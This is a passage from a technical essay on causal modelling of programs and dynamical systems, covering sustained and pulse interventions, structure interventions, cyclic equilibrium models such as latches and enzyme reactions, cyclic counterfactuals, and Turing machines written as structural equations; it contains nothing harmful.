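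Ibeling and Icard's proof relies on the fact that a program can detect a sustained intervention and change what it does in response. The program flips a variable and checks whether its value has changed. If it hasn't, the variable is being held. The program can then flip the variable back and continue. Ibeling and Icard use this test to build a program for any consistent set of statements about what would happen if various variables were held. The program finds out which variables are held and then writes the outcome the statements require. The test would not detect a single pulse that came before it, because the flip would work as usual.

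### The story with its times put back

Suppose that each line of the neighbours' program takes one step. Then the unrolled model has the equations

- D(1) = 1 if A(0) = 1 and C(0) = 0, and otherwise D(0)
- E(2) = 1 if A(1) = 1 and B(1) = 0, and otherwise E(1)
- B(3) = D(2)
- C(4) = E(3)

and every other copy takes the value of the copy before it. In each row of this table, A is 1 throughout.

| Further intervention | B(0) | B(1) | B(2) | B(3) | B(4) | C(4) |
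|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pulse: B(4) = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pulse: B(1) = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sustained: B = 1 throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When we say that Bea would help if Alf were in trouble, "B = 1" means that B(4) = 1 at the end of the run. When we suppose that Bea is helping and ask about Cam, Icard's definition makes "B = 1" refer to all five copies of B. Composition applies to the second row, where the pulse gives B(4) the value it would have had anyway, and C(4) doesn't change. It doesn't apply to the last two rows, because B(1) would have been 0. The unrolled model therefore satisfies composition, as every acyclic model must. For sustained interventions, the correct principle is that holding B at 1 changes nothing if B would have been 1 at every step.

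The third row also shows that the hold is stronger than the story requires, since it is enough for Bea to be there when Cam looks.

Ibeling and Icard agree that the example depends on an ambiguity about when Bea is helping, and that time indices remove it. They still prefer to leave time out because they consider a general demand for explicit times "excessively stringent". People reason with statements like those about Bea and Cam without specifying times, and we may not know a program's internal order of events. They give the example of an image generator that adds both clouds and a blue sky when someone asks for a cityscape, but might leave out the clouds when someone asks for a cityscape with a blue sky. This is a good argument about everyday language but weak evidence against composition, because the blue sky in the request is part of the input, while the one in the picture is part of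 the output. If we can read a program's code, we can always specify which one we mean.

### Rewriting an equation

In 2025, Gladyshev and colleagues defined interventions on their temporal models as lists of pulses, each with its own time. The same variable can appear in a list several times. In 2026, Gladyshev and colleagues used such pulses to represent soft errors, in which a cosmic ray or radioactive decay flips a bit in a computer without damaging the hardware. They mention a recall of 6,000 Airbus aircraft after intense solar radiation was said to have corrupted flight-control data.

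A software patch is a different kind of event, because it changes what the machine will do from then on. For this they propose structure interventions. Think of the function for a variable Y as a table with one row for each combination of its parents' values. An atomic structure intervention rewrites one row at step n, so that Y gets the value y whenever its parents have the values x. In symbols, with Fᵢ for the function in force at step i,

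Fᵢ(x) = y if the intervention rewrites row x at step i, and Fᵢ(x) = Fᵢ₋₁(x) otherwise.

A rewritten row stays in effect until another intervention changes it. The function at step i−1 determines the value at step i, so a rewrite at step n first affects the value at step n+1. Several atomic interventions together can replace a whole function. One is enough to change the parity register's XOR to OR, because the two functions differ only when both arguments are 1.

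A finite list of pulses can't always reproduce the effect of a structure intervention. In a model with a single binary variable X and an equation that always gives 1, X is 1 forever after the first step. A structure intervention can make the equation always give 0, and then X is 0 forever. A finite list of pulses can force X to 0 only at the listed steps, and X returns to 1 after the last of them.

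The argument is correct, but it depends on the run being endless. A hundred pulses would be enough for a run of a hundred steps. An infinite list would be enough for an endless run, because the new rule is a constant and a sustained intervention has the same effect. We can prove more with the OR rule. Under OR, p(t) is 1 if a 1 has arrived by step t, and 0 otherwise. A pulse gives p(t) the same value whatever the inputs were, so any pulse after the start is wrong for some inputs. Without such a pulse, the register still follows XOR, and the inputs 1, 1 give 0 where OR gives 1. Resetting the start value to 1 doesn't help, because the register would then hold 1 before any 1 had arrived. Therefore, no fixed list of pulses, finite or infinite, can turn an XOR register into an OR register, even for two steps.

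### One gate, many uses

A parity register uses one XOR gate to compute p(1), p(2) and every later value. A recurrent network likewise uses the same weight matrix at every step. Some formalisms, including the temporal models of Gladyshev and colleagues, keep this sharing. *DoTime* (2026), a program that generates artificial time series for testing causal methods, also has one mechanism per variable for all time steps. Its interventions override that mechanism over a chosen set of steps.

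An unrolled graph has a separate mechanism for each copy of p, and we can replace any of them without changing the others. The graph does not represent the fact that they are all the same gate. There are 16 functions that take two bits and return one, so changing the gate once, before the run, gives 16 possible registers, while choosing a function separately for each of four steps gives 16⁴ = 65,536.

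One of the additions is a change to a single use of the gate. If the register applies OR at step 3 only, its values are 1, 1, 1, 0. This can happen in hardware, because soft errors affect logic circuits as well as memory. A researcher can also easily do it in a simulation by running a recurrent network with altered weights at one step and the original weights at all others. In a device with a permanently wired gate, there may be no practical way to do it on purpose.

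Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, distinguish an intervention, which is an operation on a model, from an action, which someone performs in the world. A model predicts the effect of an action, and so can be tested by performing it, only if we have said which intervention the action carries out. One of their examples is a simplified model of heart disease in which one type of cholesterol (LDL) does harm and another (HDL) protects. The average disease score is twice the LDL level minus the HDL level, with both levels measured from their averages. A coarser model that contains only total cholesterol predicts that raising the total by one unit raises the score by 1/2. But different actions can raise the total by one unit, and their effects differ. If the extra unit is LDL, the score rises by 2, and if it is HDL, the score falls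 by 1.

They also warn against deciding after the fact which intervention an action performed. Someone who accepts an action as the intended intervention only if the result matches the model's prediction can never find the model wrong. An unrolled graph with a separate mechanism for each step makes this mistake easy. If we try to alter the gate at step 3 and step 4 changes in a way the model didn't predict, we can always claim that we also altered the mechanism at step 4. To avoid this, we have to state beforehand which mechanisms belong to the same part, so that an action on the part changes all of them.

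A permanent change to the gate, however, is awkward to express. It is one action, but in the unrolled graph it is a separate replacement at every remaining step, and so infinitely many replacements in an endless run. We also can't easily name the gate as a cause. Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) define a cause as a smallest set of variable values, each at a given time, that we would have to change to prevent the outcome. A gate is not a variable, and they note that we would need a richer language to say that a particular equation caused something.

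We can fix this by making the rule a variable. Steele and colleagues draw the parameters of their tumour model, such as growth rates and maximum volumes, as nodes in the causal graph. Intervening on these parameters can change the dynamics because none of them depends on the tumour's size. For the register, we can add a variable r that is 0 for XOR and 1 for OR. Its rule is r(t) = r(t−1), and p(t) is p(t−1) XOR x(t) if r(t−1) = 0 and p(t−1) OR x(t) if r(t−1) = 1. One pulse, r(1) = 1, then switches the register to OR from step 2 onwards. Two pulses, r(2) = 1 and r(3) = 0, make it use OR at step 3 only.

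In the same way, if we add a second variable to the one-variable model to store X's equation, a single pulse on that variable can keep X at 0 from then on. So whether pulses can reproduce a structure intervention depends on which variables the model contains. An ordinary computer stores its program in memory along with its data, and a software patch is a set of pulses on the memory cells that hold the code. We can likewise treat a recurrent network's weights as part of its state, with each step copying them unchanged.

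A single change to a network's weights can also be equivalent to interventions of different kinds. Suppose a network has the update h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), where W and U are the weight matrices and h(0) = 0. If we set one row of W and the same row of U to zero, the corresponding unit equals tanh(0) = 0 at every step. This is a mechanism change, but it affects the rest of the network exactly as holding the unit at 0 throughout the run would.

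A modeler who adds a rule variable has to decide in advance which rules it can represent. If r has only the values 0 and 1, to select between XOR and OR, no value of r makes the register ignore its input. Allowing that would take more values, up to 16 to cover every function of two bits. Some rule also always remains outside the state. The function that applies XOR or OR depending on r is itself a mechanism that every step uses, and changing it with a pulse would require another variable.

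## Cyclic models and equilibrium

We can keep one variable for each quantity instead of unrolling the process, leave the loop in the graph, and treat the equations as conditions that must all hold at once. Economists do this when they calculate the price at which supply equals demand without describing the trades that lead to it.

A cyclic causal model of this kind may have one solution, several or none. Even a single solution may have little to do with what the system does when it runs. (Loops can also appear in a graph because someone has merged several time steps into one, which is a separate problem.)

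### Solvable and uniquely solvable

*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016), an early version of *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, defines solvability for any group of variables in a model. The model is solvable with respect to the group if some function of the variables outside the group gives the group's variables values that satisfy all their equations. It is uniquely solvable with respect to the group if no other values satisfy them. If the model has random background variables, both definitions ignore exceptions with probability zero. When the group contains every variable, we can just call the model solvable or uniquely solvable.

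The definition refers to groups because of interventions. If we hold some variables fixed, the remaining ones form a group whose equations we still have to solve, with the held values as inputs. One of Bongers and colleagues' examples, with its random terms left out, has three equations:

- x1 = x2
- x2 = x1 + x3
- x3 = −x1

The only solution sets all three variables to 0. If we fix x3 at 1, the first equation requires x1 and x2 to be equal and the second requires x2 to be larger by 1, so there is no solution. If we also fix x2 at 1, the model has a solution again, with x1 = 1. In the original model, x3 cancelled the influence of x1 on x2. The first intervention removed that cancellation and left a loop between x1 and x2 whose equations no values satisfy, and the second broke the loop.

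An acyclic model can't behave like this, because every group of variables in it is uniquely solvable. Some cyclic models also have this property, and any model that has it is called simple. A simple model stays simple under every hard intervention.

### A loop that never settles

Let x be a bit with the equation x = 1 − x. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies it, so the model is not solvable. Applying the same rule at every time step, x(t+1) = 1 − x(t), gives a well-defined process that alternates between 0 and 1. Engineers produce regular electrical pulses in much this way, by connecting an odd number of inverters in a ring. Fixing x at 0 stops the oscillation and so gives the cyclic model a solution.

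If x can be any real number, the equation x = 1 − x has the solution x = 1/2. The process stays at 1/2 if it starts there. From any other starting value a, it alternates between a and 1 − a forever, so the solution is the average of the two values but the process never reaches it.

### A latch with two solutions

A latch is a small circuit that stores one bit. It can be built from two NOR gates, each of which gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 0. Each gate's output is an input to the other:

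- Q = NOR(R, P)
- P = NOR(S, Q)

S ("set") and R ("reset") come from outside, and Q is the stored bit.

| S | R | Solutions for Q, P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0 and 0, 1 |

When S = 1 and R = 0, Q becomes 1 and stays 1 after S returns to 0. When R = 1 and S = 0, Q becomes 0 and stays 0 after R returns to 0. The circuit therefore acts as a memory in the last row of the table. The equations correctly give the two values the latch can hold, but the current inputs don't determine which one it holds. That depends on whether S or R was last at 1.

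We can recover the history by giving each gate a one-step delay, so that Q(t) = NOR(R(t), P(t−1)) and P(t) = NOR(S(t), Q(t−1)). Suppose the latch starts with Q = 0 and P = 1, R stays at 0, and S is 1 for two steps.

| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input S(t) | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q(t) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P(t) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If S had stayed at 0, Q would be 0 at step 4, with exactly the same inputs at steps 3 and 4.

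Even the full history of the inputs does not always determine what the latch stores. When S and R are both 1, both outputs are 0. If both inputs then return to 0 at the same moment and the gates have equal delays, the outputs alternate between both being 1 and both being 0, without reaching either solution. If the gate for Q is slightly faster, Q becomes 1 and P stays at 0, and if the gate for P is faster, P becomes 1 and Q stays at 0. The stored value therefore depends on the order of the two updates, which the cyclic equations do not represent.

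One could try to choose between the solutions by assigning them probabilities. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) gives a rule for doing so in any model with finitely many values and at least one solution. The rule amounts to cutting the loop at one variable, inserting a random value there, computing once round the loop, and keeping only the runs that return the inserted value. In the latch with S = R = 0, both values of P come back unchanged, so the rule gives each content probability 1/2, even though a latch that was last set holds 1 with certainty.

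The rule also changes the probabilities of the inputs. Suppose two fair coins determine S and R, so both are 0 with probability 1/4. This combination has two solutions and each of the other three has one, so the rule gives it a probability of 2/5. That can't be right for coins tossed outside the circuit. Ferradini and colleagues also have other loops in mind, including the causal loops that some solutions of general relativity allow, where there is no earlier state to use.

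### A solution that the process moves away from

The pair x = 2y + 1 and y = x has exactly one solution, x = y = −1. Each variable on its own is also uniquely solvable, so the model is simple. If we start both variables at 0 and keep applying the two equations together, we get:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

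The distance from −1 doubles every two steps. The process stays at the solution only if it starts there exactly.

The solution also responds to changes in the wrong direction. If we replace the constant 1 with 2, so that x = 2y + 2, the solution falls from −1 to −2, but the running process goes through 2, 6 and 14 instead of 1, 3 and 7. The cyclic model therefore implies that a larger constant lowers x, when it raises x at every step of the process. Holding y at 0 breaks the loop, and with the original constant both the model and the process then give x = 1.

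*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) distinguishes whether linear equations have a unique solution from whether a process reaches it. If a and b are the two coefficients round a loop of two variables, there is a unique solution whenever ab is not 1, but repeated updating reaches it from every starting point only if ab lies between −1 and 1. Here ab = 2, so there is a unique solution, but repeated updating does not reach it from every starting point.

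### When the solution is a resting state

According to *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, several earlier writers made a cyclic model meaningful by requiring its equations to have a unique stable fixed point, a state that doesn't change when we apply the equations and to which the process returns after a disturbance. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start instead from a system that changes continuously and derive the cyclic model from it:

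1. Write one differential equation per variable, which gives the variable's rate of change.
2. Set every rate to zero, and label each resulting equation with the variable whose rate it described. Without the labels, we wouldn't know which equation to replace when we intervene on a variable.
3. Solve each labelled equation for its own variable, with the other variables held fixed. The result is that variable's mechanism.

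The third step requires a condition that Mooij and colleagues call structural stability. For each variable, there must be a set of other variables, including all those that directly affect it, such that the system settles into a single state when the set is held fixed. Their main theorem concerns interventions that last for the whole run. Suppose the system is structurally stable both with and without the intervention, and that under the intervention it reaches the same resting state from every starting state. Then this resting state is the only solution of the cyclic model under the same intervention.

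Their example is a row of masses joined by springs, with friction, between two walls. With two masses, three identical springs, and walls at positions 0 and 3, each mass rests midway between its neighbours, so Q1 = Q2/2 and Q2 = (Q1 + 3)/2. The only solution is Q1 = 1 and Q2 = 2. If we clamp the second mass at 1, the equation for Q1 gives 1/2, and the first mass comes to rest there after oscillating. If we release the second mass, both return to 1 and 2. The cycle in the model represents the real effect of each position on the other, and the model gives the correct resting positions whichever masses we clamp.

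Other systems reach equilibrium as a whole but fail the condition in the third step. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) discusses a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. The water level changes at a rate proportional to inflow minus outflow. If we hold inflow and outflow at different values, the level rises or falls without end, and if we hold them equal, it stays where it was. The level's equation alone therefore doesn't determine the level. The tub settles only because a higher level increases the pressure, which increases the outflow. A program line that adds each input to a running total has the same form as the level's equation, so it has no resting value on its own either.

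The bathtub also shows how the arrows in a set of resting equations can mislead. Let the outflow be the drain size times the pressure, in suitable units. With an inflow of 6 and a drain of size 2, the pressure at rest is 3. If we widen the drain to 3, the resting pressure falls to 2, but the resting outflow is still 6 because it has to equal the inflow. The outflow equation contains the drain size, yet changing the drain affects the outflow only until the water level has fallen.

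For processes in discrete steps, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves a result that links cyclic models to causal abstraction. The detailed model is an unrolled linear process X(t+1) = A·X(t) + E, where the matrix A is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. The map τ takes a whole history to its limit, and ω takes a sustained intervention to a hard intervention on the corresponding timeless variable. Under these maps, the cyclic model exactly predicts the limit for every sustained intervention. The theorem does not cover pulses, which leave the limit unchanged because their effect dies out in a contracting process.

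The random term E in this theorem is the same at every step, which affects the long-run distribution. Take X(t+1) = 0.5·X(t) + E, where E has variance 1. If E is drawn once per run, X settles at 2E, and its variance across runs is 4. The timeless equation X = 0.5·X + E gives the same answer. If E is drawn afresh at each step, X never settles, and its long-run variance is 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. For processes with fresh draws, *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) reports a negative result on finding a timeless model that matches both the long-run distribution and the effects of sustained interventions.

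Mooij and colleagues point out that describing a process only by its resting state loses information, such as how fast the process settles, so processes with different dynamics can have the same cyclic model. Some processes never come to rest even though their equilibrium equations have a solution. The paper's example is a standard model of rabbits and wolves, in which the rabbits' per-capita growth rate is a − b × wolves and the wolves' per-capita rate of decline is c − d × rabbits. One resting state has c/d rabbits and a/b wolves, but unless the populations start there, they circle around it forever.

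### Resting states that depend on the start

The latch has no unique solution because it can rest in two states. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proves that for some systems of this kind, no structural causal model over the given variables is adequate. The paper considers a reaction in which an enzyme E and a substrate S combine at rate k1 to form a complex C, which either separates back into S and E at rate k−1 or breaks up into a product P and free E at rate k2. Substrate flows in at a constant rate k0, and product flows out.

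Each enzyme molecule is either free (E) or bound in a complex (C), so the total E + C never changes. This total affects the equilibrium. The simulations use k0 = 0.4, k−1 = 0.3, k1 = 1 and k2 = 1.1. The amount of complex at equilibrium is k0/k2, about 0.36, whatever the initial amounts. If the total enzyme is 1, the equilibrium amounts of free enzyme and substrate are about 0.64 and 0.8. If the total is 2, they are about 1.64 and 0.31.

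The proof works by holding all the variables but one:

1. If we hold E, C and P, the substrate comes to rest at S = (k0 + k−1·C)/(k1·E). Any causal model that predicts this correctly must have this equation, or an equivalent one, as the mechanism for S.
2. The same reasoning fixes the mechanisms for E, C and P.
3. These four equations don't contain the starting amounts, and they have many solutions. The mechanisms for E and C are the same condition, k1·S·E = (k−1 + k2)·C, solved once for each variable. The four equations thus impose only three conditions on four quantities.
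4. The actual resting state is one of the solutions, and nothing in the model selects it.

The same argument applies to the latch. If we hold P fixed, Q settles at NOR(R, P), and if we hold Q fixed, P settles at NOR(S, Q). Any causal model over S, R, P and Q that correctly predicts the results of these interventions must therefore have the latch's two equations. When S = R = 0, they reduce to Q = 1 − P and P = 1 − Q, which are again equivalent.

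Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models as a remedy. A causal constraint is an equation together with a list of the sets of variables on which we can intervene without disabling it. An ordinary mechanism is the special case of a constraint that holds unless we intervene on its own variable. For the enzyme, one extra constraint is that E + C equals its starting total, which holds unless we intervene on E, C or both. Another is that S − E equals its starting value, which applies only when we hold C at exactly k0/k2. If we hold C at any other value, S − E rises or falls at a constant rate forever, so there is no equilibrium and the constraints have no solution.

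The 2013 paper applies the same method to the rabbits and wolves. If we hold the number of wolves above a/b, the rabbits die out. If we hold it below a/b, the rabbits multiply without limit and never reach an equilibrium. At exactly a/b, the number of rabbits stays where it started. The paper concludes that the rabbits die out at every level other than a/b, but this is correct only for levels above a/b.

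Another theorem establishes that every system of differential equations with a unique solution for each initial condition has a causal constraints model that gives its equilibria under all sustained interventions. The proof writes the final state directly into a separate constraint for each set of variables on which we might intervene, so the resulting model only tabulates the equilibria. Building a compact model requires finding the system's conserved quantities, such as the total enzyme. Causal constraints models also lacked a graph of the usual kind when the paper appeared.

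For the latch, we could add the constraint that Q keeps its starting value as long as S = R = 0, which selects the right solution if the inputs never change. But a latch is useful because its inputs change, and each new setting creates a new starting value for the next period. We need time indices again to keep track of these values.

### Counterfactuals when the model has a loop

Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in a particular case, are harder to answer with cyclic models than questions about the general effect of an intervention. The usual method makes two copies of the model, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under an intervention. The copies share the same random background variables, so they describe the same case. If either copy has several solutions or none, the answer is ambiguous or missing.

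*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) gives conditions under which this can't happen. A shift-scale intervention replaces a variable's mechanism f with a·f + b. For example, everyone might get 20 per cent more of a drug than they otherwise would. The variable still responds to its parents unless a = 0, in which case the intervention is a hard one that sets the variable to b.

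Their main assumption is that the mechanisms, taken together, form a contraction: there is a constant κ below 1 such that, with the background fixed, applying all the mechanisms to two different sets of values leaves them at most κ times as far apart. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point. If we hold some variables fixed, the mechanisms of the others still form a contraction, so every group of variables is uniquely solvable and the model is simple. A shift-scale intervention that multiplies some mechanisms by factors between −1 and 1 and adds constants doesn't increase any distance, so the model remains a contraction. The two-copy model is then uniquely solvable, and every such counterfactual has one answer. The same holds after several of these interventions in a row.

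In their worked example, consumption C and income I depend on each other:

- C = 0.5·I + 1 + E_C
- I = 0.4·C + 0.5 + E_I

A policy multiplies the right side of the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1. Suppose a household has C = 1.5 and I = 1. Its background terms are then E_C = 0 and E_I = −0.1. We keep these terms, change the income equation and solve again, which gives I = 1.95 and C = 1.98. The household would have earned and spent these amounts under the policy, provided that the equations describe a state to which income and consumption settle.

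*SCOUT* (2026) notes that a simple model need not remain simple under soft interventions, which change a mechanism without removing its parents. The household model shows how this can happen. For scale factors above 1, Saha and colleagues can guarantee a unique solution if the factor times κ is below 1. Here κ is 0.5, so the guarantee covers factors below 2. In fact there is a unique solution for every factor except 5, at which the loop passes on each change in income at full strength. With a factor of 10 and no background terms, the solution is I = −9 and C = −3.5, but repeated updating from 0 grows without limit and never reaches it, as with x = 2y + 1.

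The theorem therefore covers only some of the models with well-defined counterfactuals, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that many feedback systems with a unique equilibrium violate their assumption somewhere. The assumption excludes every loop in a digital circuit. Two states that differ in one bit are at distance 1, and a contraction must map them to states less than 1 apart, which for bits means identical states. Changing a bit then has no effect on the next values, so no variable can depend on another. Models with continuous variables can satisfy the assumption, but those that do can't store anything indefinitely. If κ is 0.5, a difference between two starting states shrinks to less than a millionth of its size in 20 steps.

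### Computing by settling

A cyclic model represents a computation well if its result is a state that it reaches from any start, and if we only ask about interventions that last until it gets there. Consider a program that finds the shortest distances from town A to towns B and C. The roads are 4 km from A to B, 1 km from A to C, and 2 km between B and C. The distances satisfy

- b = min(4, c + 2)
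- c = min(1, b + 2)

The only solution is b = 3 and c = 1. A program can start with very large values and apply both rules until nothing changes, which gives (b, c) = (4, 1), then (3, 1), then (3, 1) again. If we hold c at 5, both the program and the equations give b = 4. If we set c to 0 for a single step, b falls to 2 and then returns to 3. The cyclic model can't represent this pulse, but that doesn't matter here because the pulse doesn't affect the final result.

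If the road between B and C is shortened to 0 km, the equations become b = min(4, c) and c = min(1, b), and any common value up to 1 is a solution. Starting from large values, the program still reaches the right answer, b = c = 1. But if we then set both values to 0 for one step, they remain at 0 forever, and if we set only c to 0 for one step, simultaneous updating makes the two values alternate between 0 and 1. Changing this one distance therefore lets the program store a value or oscillate, and its equations no longer determine its result.

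Even with the original roads, we can't tell from the equations how the program found the distances. Another program might settle the nearest town's distance first, use it to correct the other, and calculate each only once. It would also get b = 3 and c = 1. To find out which of the two programs a device runs, we have to look at the values it holds before it finishes.

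## Programs with unbounded loops

The shortest-distance program repeats its two rules until nothing changes. A map with three towns needs a few rounds and a map with a million towns may need thousands, but the code is the same for both and doesn't specify how many rounds to run. An unrolled graph has one copy of each variable per round, so we can't draw it in advance.

Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021) write in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* that an ordinary causal graph is equivalent to a straight-line program, a finite sequence of operations without branches or loops. Branches are easier to handle than loops because a mechanism can contain a condition, like the one that decides whether Bea intends to help. If a loop always runs four times, we can write out its body four times. But if the number of rounds has no upper limit, no finite graph covers every input. We can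 then either allow infinitely many variables or use the program itself as the causal model.

### Infinitely many variables

An endless run of the parity register has infinitely many variables but, by the earlier induction on t, only one solution. Each variable has only finitely many ancestors (its parents, their parents, and so on back to the start), so we can calculate p(1000) from 2,000 values and ignore the rest of the graph. The same is true of any process that has a first step and whose variables each have finitely many parents.

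Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, use a weaker condition that still rules out a second solution. We must be able to assign each variable a whole number, its time, so that its mechanism uses only variables with earlier times. A variable may then have infinitely many parents, because we can still determine all the values at time 0, then those at time 1, and so on. To keep every value computable, they also require a program that calculates the mechanisms. Such a program reads only finitely many values before it answers, although which ones it reads can depend on the values it has already read.

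The endless chain from the first section violates this condition because the times would have to decrease forever. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) uses the same chain as an example and gives a more general condition. There is a unique solution if the dependencies are well-founded, meaning that no infinite sequence has each variable depending on the next. In another example, each variable is half the next if the next is even, and three times the next plus 1 if it is odd. This graph has no loops either, but its solutions include 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on.

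We could never confirm by experiment that a system contains such a chain. Ibeling and Icard prove that a model whose variables have times can contain any finite number of the chain's links, but not all of them.

### Continuous time

A computer that works in steps has no infinite backward chains of dependence, but they are unavoidable if we give a process one variable for every moment of continuous time. Suppose that X(0) = 0 and that X(t) = X(t/2) at every later time. Then X(1) depends on X(1/2), which depends on X(1/4), and so on without end. These equations hold if X is always 0, but they also hold if X is 0 at time 0 and 1 at every later time, because halving a positive time never gives 0. To exclude the second solution, we have to require X to be continuous, which is a condition on the whole trajectory that no single variable's mechanism can express.

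We could approximate continuous time by short steps. Peters and Halpern object that the modeler then has to devise approximate equations for each system, choose a step length, and check that the results don't depend on it. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current size, its true value at time 1 is about 0.37. Steps of 0.1 give 0.35, steps of 0.5 give 0.25, and a single step of 1 gives 0.

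The generalized structural-equations model replaces the equations with a function that gives the set of possible outcomes for each allowed intervention and each setting of the outside inputs. The only requirement is that every outcome agree with the intervention. If the system follows differential equations, the outcomes are the trajectories that solve these equations wherever nobody intervenes.

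Their example is a circuit with a voltage source, a coil, and a capacitor that breaks if its charge exceeds 6. With the values they choose, the charge follows 4 − 4cos(t/2) and passes 6 just after time 4. Setting the charge to 0 at time 4 doesn't keep the capacitor from breaking, because the current continues to flow. The charge later reaches about 9.4, more than the 8 it would have reached without the intervention. If we instead hold the current at 0 from time 3 to time 4, the charge afterwards stays between about 3.7 and 4.3.

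Generalized models can also represent some situations with finitely many variables that ordinary models can't. Suppose Suzy turns over one of two shells, one of which hides a dollar, and the house then turns over the other. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, but she wins the dollar only if she picked the right one. Her winnings therefore depend on which intervention took place, which can't be determined from the final state of the shells. An ordinary causal model would need another variable for her choice.

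Peters and Halpern acknowledge that the usual graphical methods no longer apply to these more general models. They also prove that their models have the same expressive power as the causal constraints models of the previous section. Halpern and Peters (2022), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, give a complete set of axioms for the generalized models, but the axiom that excludes loops has to be stronger than in the finite case. For equations that include random noise, *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) adds its own solvability condition, which guarantees that each intervention leads to a single probability distribution.

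The generalized model is a poor choice for ordinary programs. They run in steps, so they don't need its added generality, and it omits the mechanisms we need to distinguish two programs that get the same results in different ways.

### A Turing machine written as equations

A program may need unlimited memory as well as unlimited time. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, has a finite table of rules, an endless tape of cells that each contain one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) write such a machine as a temporal structural equation model. Each variable has finitely many possible values, and its next value depends on the current values of at most five variables.

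The variable S is the machine's state. For each whole number i, positive, negative or zero, the variable Xi is the symbol i cells to the right of the head. X0 is therefore the symbol under the head, and X−1 is the one to its left. At each step, the machine's table uses S and X0 to look up a new state, a symbol to write and a direction. The equations are:

- S takes the new state.
- If the head moves right, each Xi takes the value of Xi+1, except that X−1 takes the symbol just written.
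- If the head moves left, each Xi takes the value of Xi−1, except that X1 takes the symbol just written.
- If the state is final, nothing changes.

A machine can add 1 to a binary number, as the line x := x + 1 does in the first section. The tape holds the number with its lowest digit first, and the head starts on that digit. In state c (for "carry"), the machine replaces a 1 with a 0, moves right and stays in c. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1, moves right and enters the final state h. In this table, the machine starts with the number 3, and # is a blank.

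| Step | S | X−3 | X−2 | X−1 | X0 | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | # | # | # | 1 | 1 | # |
| 1 | c | # | # | 0 | 1 | # | # |
| 2 | c | # | 0 | 0 | # | # | # |
| 3 | h | 0 | 0 | 1 | # | # | # |

The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4 with its lowest digit first. The machine takes one step more than the number of 1s at the start of the tape, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every input. Each value still has finitely many ancestors. For example, the state at step 3 depends only on the starting state and the five starting symbols from X−2 to X2.

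Geiger and colleagues proposed to intervene by holding tape cells fixed, but no variable in these equations represents the same cell at every step. The cell with the lowest digit is X0 at step 0, X−1 at step 1, X−2 at step 2 and X−3 at step 3. To hold it at 1, we must pulse each of these variables in turn, and the machine then ends with 1, 0, 1, which is 5. If the machine had started with the number 1, it would have stopped at step 2 and the cell would have remained X−2, so no fixed list of pulses can hold this cell for every input. Holding X0 at 1 throughout is a different intervention. It represents a broken reader that registers a 1 whatever the tape contains, and it makes the machine write 0s forever.

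We could also leave the cells in place. Each cell's variable would contain its symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. Its next value would depend only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. One sustained intervention could then hold a cell's symbol fixed, but we would have to find the head before we could change what it reads. Both sets of equations describe the same machine, and the choice between them depends on the interventions we want to study.

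Gladyshev and colleagues prove that their encoding is correct by showing that if the machine and the equations match at one step, they match at the next, whether the head moves left, the head moves right, or the state is final. So the machine accepts a string if and only if the equations reach a final state. Temporal models with one variable for each whole number can therefore carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

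Their other main result models linear bounded automata with finitely many variables. These are Turing machines that can't leave a stretch of tape between two end markers. They can, for example, recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's and equally many c's. For a tape with n cells between the markers, the model has 2n + 3 variables. The automata may choose at random between several rules, so a single variable, X0, holds the state, the last symbol written and the last direction. If each of these had its own equation, the model could combine the state from one rule with the direction from another.

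The number of variables depends on n, so this theorem provides a separate model for each tape length. A single model with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, has finitely many configurations. Without random choices, it must eventually cycle, so it can't count without limit.

Gladyshev and colleagues also give an encoding in which one variable holds the automaton's entire configuration. It produces the same runs, but they point out that we can't use it to intervene on the symbol under the head. Chalmers found the same fault in automata whose states have no parts. Proving that a causal model accepts the right strings therefore doesn't establish that we can use it to answer our causal questions.

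### The program as the model

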